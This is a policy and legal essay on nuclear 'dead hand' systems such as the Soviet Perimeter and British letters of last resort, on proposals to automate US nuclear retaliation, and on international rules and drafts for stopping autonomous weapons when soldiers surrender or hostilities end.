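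American intelligence had watched a test of this chain on 13 November 1984 without understanding it. Two Soviet missiles took off 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned that a simulated war room in Leningrad had activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the transmission worked, but much weaker evidence about who or what would have made the decision in a real war.

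Requiring three conditions gives less protection than it seems to, because one event could meet two of them. If a false sign of an explosion and an accidental loss of contact were independent, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance during a crisis, both would occur in only one crisis in a million. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, perhaps from an accident or one stray missile, could cut the lines and set off the sensors together. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion. If that explosion had killed them, the officers in the bunker would have had to decide whether to retaliate with far less information.

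### Was it ever automatic?

*Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006) describes the best document, an internal Central Committee paper from 1985. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, headed the department that oversaw the arms industry. He complained that nobody had given adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis, with notice to the adversary. He wrote this after the 1984 test, so whatever the Soviet military tested was evidently not what he wanted. Podvig concludes that the proposal lacked support among the leadership and that the system never ran in a fully automated mode.

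Hoffman reaches a similar conclusion. In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book, he calls the resulting system semi-automatic. He told Daily Kos that designers had drawn up plans for a fully automatic version, but then "even they thought it was too risky". Podvig repeatedly cites Yarynich's book and Hoffman also relied on Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would be.

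Rijmenants (2010), a blogger on the history of codes, cites contrary testimony from an interview with Vitaly Kataev, a former Central Committee staff member. In Kataev's account, once leaders lifted a block at the centre, sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and air density would launch the command missile automatically. Blair also leaned towards the view that the system was automated, writing that a small team had to be present only for "certain mechanical procedures". Podvig replied that Blair had confused missiles firing without their local crews with a launch decision made without people.

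A fully automatic mode probably never entered service. Podvig's distinction is a good one, and Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if the system already did what he was asking for. But Podvig also says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. An officer whose orders are to confirm three facts and then launch adds less judgement than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

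The officer could still refuse, though. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles were on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation and reported the alarm as false. He is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, which may overstate his role, since Soviet procedure was to wait for explosions before ordering a launch. But he did reject a warning from his equipment at a very tense time.

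Less is certain about the present system. Hoffman wrote that it still exists, and Blair said in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it. Podvig thinks Russia's basic procedures have probably stayed much the same because the main factors that shaped the Soviet ones have not changed. However, Russian doctrine since 2020 has explicitly allowed a launch on reliable warning of a missile attack, before anything explodes. Podvig notes that this may partly be meant to keep enemies guessing.

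The United States dealt with the same fear by delegating. Presidents gave senior and middle-ranking generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, according to Blair (2014), while the Soviet leadership could not accept delegating that power and automated instead. The two approaches differed, but they also overlapped. Blair says American commanders could act on much the same conditions as Perimeter, namely lost contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions at home. If Podvig is right about the reserve post, Perimeter also involved delegation, to a few officers supported by extensive automation.

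### Britain's letters of last resort

British nuclear submarines carry letters from the prime minister for use if command is lost. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each Vanguard-class submarine, after a briefing on what the missiles can do. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a crew opens its letter only after determining that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming. If that never happens, officials destroy the letters unopened when the next prime minister takes over.

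The contents of the letters are secret. *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack*, by Pollock, quotes a 2002 magazine review that lists four options: put the submarine under American command, sail to Australia, attack Moscow, or let the commander use his own judgement. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the Ministry of Defence says it holds no information on the options. If the list is right, British retaliation is not automatic even after the country's destruction. Forces News reports that Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, told the BBC he would have found it "very, very difficult indeed" to agree to using a nuclear weapon. An enemy cannot tell whether the current letter was written by someone equally reluctant, and most of the deterrent effect comes from that uncertainty.

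The commander's hardest task is to work out from silence whether the British state still exists. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes a series of checks that includes listening for radio transmissions. The best-known check is whether the crew can still hear *Today*, the BBC's morning news programme. The historian Peter Hennessy, quoted in Business Insider, calls failing to pick it up for a few days "the ultimate test". Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) describes the story as probably untrue. Even if *Today* is one of the checks, it would be odd for the navy to rely on it alone.

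A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that in ordinary times there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack has destroyed Britain in any given three days, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault stops the submarine hearing *Today* for that long. After three silent days, the chance that Britain has been destroyed is only about 1 per cent. If the crew also fails to pick up any foreign station, which would happen by accident 1 time in 100, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. In a severe crisis, the commander might already have put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and the missing programme alone would raise it to 99 per cent.

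The same silence justifies very different conclusions depending on what the commander knew before he lost contact. The second check also has to be independent of the first. A broken aerial would cut off both *Today* and the foreign stations, so the crew would learn nothing from the second check.

A submarine is harder to find than a bunker near Moscow, so its commander can keep listening for days without losing the ability to fire.

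### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States build an automated system of its own. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. Their proposed AI system would act on responses decided in advance. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) asked whether the existing system would let a president decide accurately in time, and answered, "We do not know."

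The name is misleading, because Perimeter was for the case in which the leaders were dead and nuclear weapons had already exploded, while Lowther and McGiffin were mainly worried about a president who is alive but too slow. A machine that solves that problem has to act on warning of an attack, while the missiles are still in the air. It therefore depends on the kind of data that was wrong in 1983, which the Soviet designers deliberately avoided relying on.

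Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button and saw "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, was a more surprising critic. He said in September 2019 that nobody in the department was keener on AI than he was, but that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

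The submarines that the United States already keeps at sea also weaken the case for the proposal. They would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate hours or days later, so a president has little need to respond within ten minutes. Somebody must still be left to give the order, but the United States could address that weakness by protecting the line of succession and the radio links, without automating the decision. Lowther and McGiffin are right, though, that missiles on submarines are of little use if no order can reach them, and outsiders cannot easily judge how well American communications would survive.

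Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. This may be partly why the idea keeps coming back.

### Silence as a reason to act

Ways of stopping a weapon differ most when no message arrives. The table compares a weapon its owner can recall, one with a timer and no receiver, one that needs renewed permission, and a dead-hand system.

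| Design | A genuine stop order arrives | The link is jammed | The government collapses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Stops | Fights on, and misses any stop order | Fights on until its fuel runs out, unless a successor has the keys | Attacks after the war has ended |
| Expiry | Cannot hear it, and fights on until the time limit | Stops at the time limit | Stops at the time limit | Attacks after an early peace, or stops in mid-battle |
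| Renewable permission | Stops at once, or when the permission runs out | Stops when the permission runs out | Stops when the permission runs out | Stops while its own side still needs it |
| Dead hand | Stands down, if it has not yet fired | Comes closer to firing | Fires, if its other conditions hold | Starts or widens an attack that no living leader ordered |

In the lower three rows, jamming and collapse have the same effect on the weapon, because a receiver cannot tell whether its government's signal has been jammed or the government has collapsed. When the signal is lost, a weapon that needs its permission renewed stops, while a dead hand attacks. Stopping by mistake can lose a battle or some drones, but a mistaken attack by a dead hand would be nuclear.

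Perimeter's sensors were meant to reduce that doubt by detecting nuclear explosions. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its government ceased to exist, but there had been no nuclear explosion, so the conditions for a launch were not met. A similar system for conventional weapons would lack this safeguard. Suppose an army programmed a drone fleet to attack everything beyond the front if it lost contact with headquarters and detected heavy bombing nearby. Jamming and a single air raid would be enough to trigger the attack, and both can happen on any day of an ordinary war.

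A dead hand could in principle help to end a war, because an attacker who knows that killing the enemy's leaders will trigger retaliation has a strong reason to leave them alive. Someone would then still be able to order a stop, which was Schelling's concern. The Soviet Union lost this benefit by keeping Perimeter secret. American planners targeting the Soviet leadership might have hoped to frighten the survivors into a settlement, without knowing that the strike could launch the whole arsenal.

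Once the leaders are dead, the system makes a settlement harder to reach. If a Soviet minister had survived in a provincial city, taken over and decided to surrender, he would have had to contact the officers in the bunker, who had never expected to hear from him, and persuade them to stop before they finished their checklist. After the missiles had launched, nobody could have called them back.

The British arrangement leaves more room to stop, because a commander who sails to Australia or joins the Americans comes back under an authority that can tell him the war is over. But a letter ordering him to attack could be years old, and the prime minister who wrote it could not have foreseen how the war would go. If he heard an unfamiliar voice announce Britain's surrender on the radio, he would have to decide whether to believe it, as Onoda did, while in command of nuclear missiles.

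When contact with command is lost, a system can pass the decision to attack to another person instead of launching automatically. The letters do this when they leave the decision to the commander's judgement, and Perimeter worked this way too if its officers really were free to refuse. This keeps much of the deterrent, because the enemy cannot count on a refusal, and it leaves someone who can take in new information. It does not help with a drone that has no crew. The fear of decapitation is also much weaker for most non-nuclear weapons, since a country that loses contact with some of its drones for a night can usually send others in the morning.

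### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said so together. The United States, Britain and France had made their own promises in 2022. The American promise was wider, because it covered a president's decisions to start and to end nuclear use, and the steps that inform those decisions.

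Congress followed in December 2024 with a policy statement in the annual defence law, saying that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, without the support of the United States or Russia. Russia has not joined a statement like the one from Lima.

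These promises rule out less than they appear to. Perimeter, with three officers in a bunker, would arguably satisfy the Lima wording, and so would a president who approves within minutes whatever a computer recommends. Other governments also cannot check the software. Still, the statement makes a fully automatic system harder to justify in public, and officials in either government could cite it against a proposal to build one.

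AI is also entering other parts of the system. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, the United States is modernising its nuclear command network, and its early-warning equipment already partly automates the detection and tracking of launches. She thinks AI could improve how this information is processed and checked. But a president with ten minutes to decide cannot examine the raw data, so the decision can only be as good as the information the president is given.

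The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that countries are integrating AI into these systems faster than they are putting safeguards in place, and calls for new fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Such a review could establish what a country's systems would do if they lost contact with its leaders. Outsiders still cannot say with confidence what Russia's systems would do, 42 years after the 1984 test.

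## Rules and proposals on stopping autonomous weapons

The rules on stopping autonomous weapons are scattered across old treaties, an American policy document and several drafts. The two questions that matter for each are whether it protects someone who is surrendering and whether it requires an army to switch its weapons off when hostilities end.

### Duties to stop in existing law

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. A soldier who has surrendered is not a lawful target, so an operator who sees his raised hands on video has to call off the strike. If an autonomous weapon has no link to an operator, the surrender may never become apparent to anyone. The weapon's user still has to check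 the target before launch, but the soldier may surrender only after that.

Article 38 of the Hague Regulations requires that the authorities and the troops be notified of an armistice "officially and in good time", and that hostilities stop at once or on the agreed date. The drafters had soldiers in mind, but the duty to stop falls on the state. A government therefore breaks the armistice if its drones keep attacking after hostilities must stop, even if it has no way to contact them.

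A serious violation entitles the other side to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. If private persons break an armistice on their own initiative, the regulations allow the injured side to demand only punishment or compensation. The stricter rule seems to fit a stray drone better because the state launched it, although the attack is a little like a private violation in that nobody in the government may have wanted it.

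Apart from the rules on mines, these treaties do not specify how a government should make sure it can stop its weapons. A government can launch weapons that have neither a receiver nor a timer, and later sign an armistice that it cannot keep because it has no way to stop them.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The January 2023 version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

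Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt tanks in one valley for three hours. It must stop when the time is up, even if it has found nothing, and it may not follow a tank into the next valley. This is a useful limit on what Sparrow calls a long leash. But the drone acts only on what the commander intended at launch. If a ceasefire begins after one hour and the link is down, the drone can keep attacking for two more hours while working as designed.

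The directive has no clause on surrender, but it requires users to follow the law of war, which protects people who surrender. It also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each strike. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender could therefore comply with the directive if its users have some lawful way to use it.

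The directive does not cover mines, the autonomous weapons most likely to outlast a war. It is also only department policy, so its limits on time and area are easier to remove than a treaty's would be. A defence secretary can rewrite it, though a 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days. The deputy secretary can waive the special review of new autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need.

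### The expert group's draft of December 2025

The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the 1996 mines protocol. Its December 2025 draft lists measures that states "should" take to keep these weapons under human judgement and control, including four that affect stopping them.

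| Measure in the draft | Effect for someone surrendering | Effect when hostilities end |
|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Lowers the risk | Helps if the time limit is short |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Little | Stops it from extending its own time limit |
| Allow timely deactivation "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Helps only if somebody notices the surrender | Makes a stop possible, but does not order one |
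| Keep to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" | Could protect infantry | None, because a tank is still a military object |

Because the draft says "and/or", a state could satisfy the deactivation measure with a timer alone, even for a drone with no receiver. The draft also sets no maximum duration, so a weapon that deactivates itself after 120 days would comply with the wording if its users could adequately anticipate and control its effects for that long.

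The phrase "military objects" could be the draft's best protection for a surrendering soldier. A soldier is not an object, so if states took the phrase literally, they would not use autonomous weapons against infantry. But the ICRC probably does not read it that way, because the measure's stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians and the ICRC still saw a need for a separate ban on targeting people.

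The draft expressly prohibits making civilians the object of attack, but it does not mention surrender or people hors de combat (out of the fight). Under the draft, their protection depends on general clauses, such as the ban on using weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war. That ban would rarely apply, because a weapon that cannot recognise surrender could still be used lawfully against incoming missiles.

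A separate clause requires states to have effective internal ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. This would help deter careless use, but the draft does not require weapons to record what they detected.

### The final report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The day before, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had circulated a revised draft and explained his changes. His explanation is in the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Most of the relevant lines can be traced from the December draft using his explanation and the delegates' statements.

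| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one of these weapons | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | A combination "operating together" that can do so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Making and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | The chair removed the paragraph |
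| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Kept, with "material" as the threshold |
| Duration and area | States should limit both | Probably kept |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or a built-in mechanism | Probably kept |

The last two entries are inferences. In den Bosch described one of the measures as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which had recommended limits on duration and area. He announced that he was removing the paragraph on manufacture, but did not announce the removal of the deactivation measure. However, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

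The new definition could matter for surrender. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record shortly before adoption that the group took a "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon finds its own, the weapon is still covered. A weapon sent against one identified infantry company may therefore fall outside the definition. If so, the measures on deactivation and time limits would not apply to it, even if half the company surrendered while it was on its way.

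It is also unclear what an army would have to deactivate. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that components "operating together" can form a loose network. One sensor finds the target, a computer elsewhere confirms it, and the nearest weapon attacks. The combination may differ from one strike to the next. Switching off one drone would not stop such a network, because the same sensor could pass the target to another drone.

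Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control at every phase. It also understood the clauses containing "must" to reflect only obligations each state already has. If other states read the report the same way, it would have little effect on their weapons.

Switzerland had called the previous day's draft a minimum basis for going further. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations. That seems fair, since states with very different interests now share a definition and a list of measures, but the report creates no duty to use them.

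### The review conference of November 2026

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had called on the convention's parties to work towards completing these elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. During the November conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count did not require states to accept the group's text as the basis for negotiations, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that governments had changed their positions.

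Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. The talks ran overnight and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

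The conference told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Supporters of a legally binding instrument had wanted a mandate to "negotiate" one. According to Jurist, states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after they have drafted it. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward.

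Both descriptions are reasonable. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, so drafting the instrument is progress. But a state that dislikes the draft in 2028 can still refuse to make it binding. Even if no state refuses, the rules would take time to apply. The amended mines protocol entered into force about 31 months after states adopted it, and at that pace a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in mid-2031.

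### The arguments for and against new law

Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm. It also said that human control is important, but that each state should choose how to exercise it.

In June 2025 the United States objected that "human control" is a new term, not a requirement of existing law, and that states interpret it differently. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States wanted the group to set out in detail what existing law requires and specific measures for meeting those requirements. At the November conference it favoured voluntary norms.

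Supporters of a treaty reply that states did not design the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some see gaps in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Austria adds that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation, and that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

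Opponents of new law have a good point about surrender. Article 41 already forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered, so a new treaty that only repeated this would add nothing. The difficulty is deciding when an army may use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender. Supporters of new law have a stronger case on the end of hostilities, because existing law requires a state to stop fighting but does not require it to build weapons that can stop.

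The Americans are also right that vague terms cause trouble. The phrase "control and human judgment" doesn't tell an engineer whether to fit a receiver. But that is a reason to write detailed rules, and detailed rules can still be binding. The technical annex to the 1996 mines protocol specifies percentages and numbers of days, and countries that join the protocol have to follow it.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia says using another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without the largest arms producers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons, but it could discourage other countries from buying them.

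### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's proposal would protect surrendering soldiers far more than any of the official texts would. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Since 2021, the ICRC has also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and for human supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapons in time.

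Under this ban, no autonomous weapon could lawfully select a man who climbs out of a trench with his hands up, so he would not need it to recognise his surrender. The ban is also easier to apply than a minimum accuracy for recognising surrender. Inspectors could check a weapon's target profiles for human shapes, as investigators found code for the target types in the Zaporizhzhia drone. However, software can be changed after an inspection.

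The law allows attacks on civilian objects that an army is using, such as a commandeered lorry. A rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are "military by nature" would bar them from selecting such objects. This would protect soldiers who surrender beside a lorry and civilians who drive similar ones. Tank crews would remain at risk, though supervision would help them if the operator had an image of the scene and a working link to the weapon.

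Armies that want these weapons mainly to kill infantry would have to give up that use. A permanent ban could also lead to more deaths if machines eventually recognised surrender better than soldiers do. But a treaty could provide for a review if tests showed good enough results.

The proposal is less complete on the end of a war. Its requirement of timely deactivation means that a person must be able to switch the weapon off, but does not require anyone to do so when hostilities end. The ICRC repeated its call for action during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Twelve days after the conference closed, it published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which argues for the ban on targeting people.

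### A duty to switch weapons off

The closest thing to a duty to switch weapons off is Article 10 of the 1996 mines protocol. It requires parties to clear minefields "without delay" after active hostilities end, or maintain them behind fences and under watch, even if there is no peace treaty. A side that no longer controls land it mined must offer technical and material help, as far as the side now in control permits.

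Article 10 may already cover some drones. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode because a person or vehicle is present, close by or touching it. A drone that lands beside a road and explodes when a lorry passes arguably fits this definition. If the drone takes off and chases the lorry, a lawyer could argue that it is no longer "placed". If an operator watching by video triggers the explosion, the drone is not a mine.

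Another protocol to the same convention, from 2003, requires the clearance of explosive remnants of war. It covers munitions that failed to explode and munitions that an army left behind unused. A drone still searching for targets fits neither category. It becomes a remnant if it crashes without exploding, so the duty to clear it starts only after it has stopped searching.

The American directive, the December draft and the ICRC's published recommendations all lack an equivalent of Article 10 for autonomous weapons in general. Nothing in the chair's account of the September changes suggests that states added one at the end. The drafts focus on whether a weapon can be stopped, probably because the people writing them were thinking about individual attacks.

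A new clause could borrow the trigger from Article 10, but it would have to place the duty on the side that launched the drone, since only that side is likely to hold the keys that stop it. Article 10's approach works for mines because whoever controls a minefield can clear it. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines, under which each country removed its own, is a better model for assigning the duty to stop drones. The clause would also need to set a specific time limit for "without delay", because a drone could attack several people in the first hour of a ceasefire, while clearing a minefield can reasonably take months.

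Some armies would object that they need automatic guns to protect their troops during a truce. A compromise, based on the option to maintain a minefield, would let an army keep weapons for defence along the line if it disclosed where they were and had a person approve every shot. The army would have to switch off everything that could attack beyond the line. A clause like this would not help in a war that fades out without any agreement, because the two sides could disagree for months about whether active hostilities had ceased. In those wars, stopping the weapons would depend mainly on the time limits.
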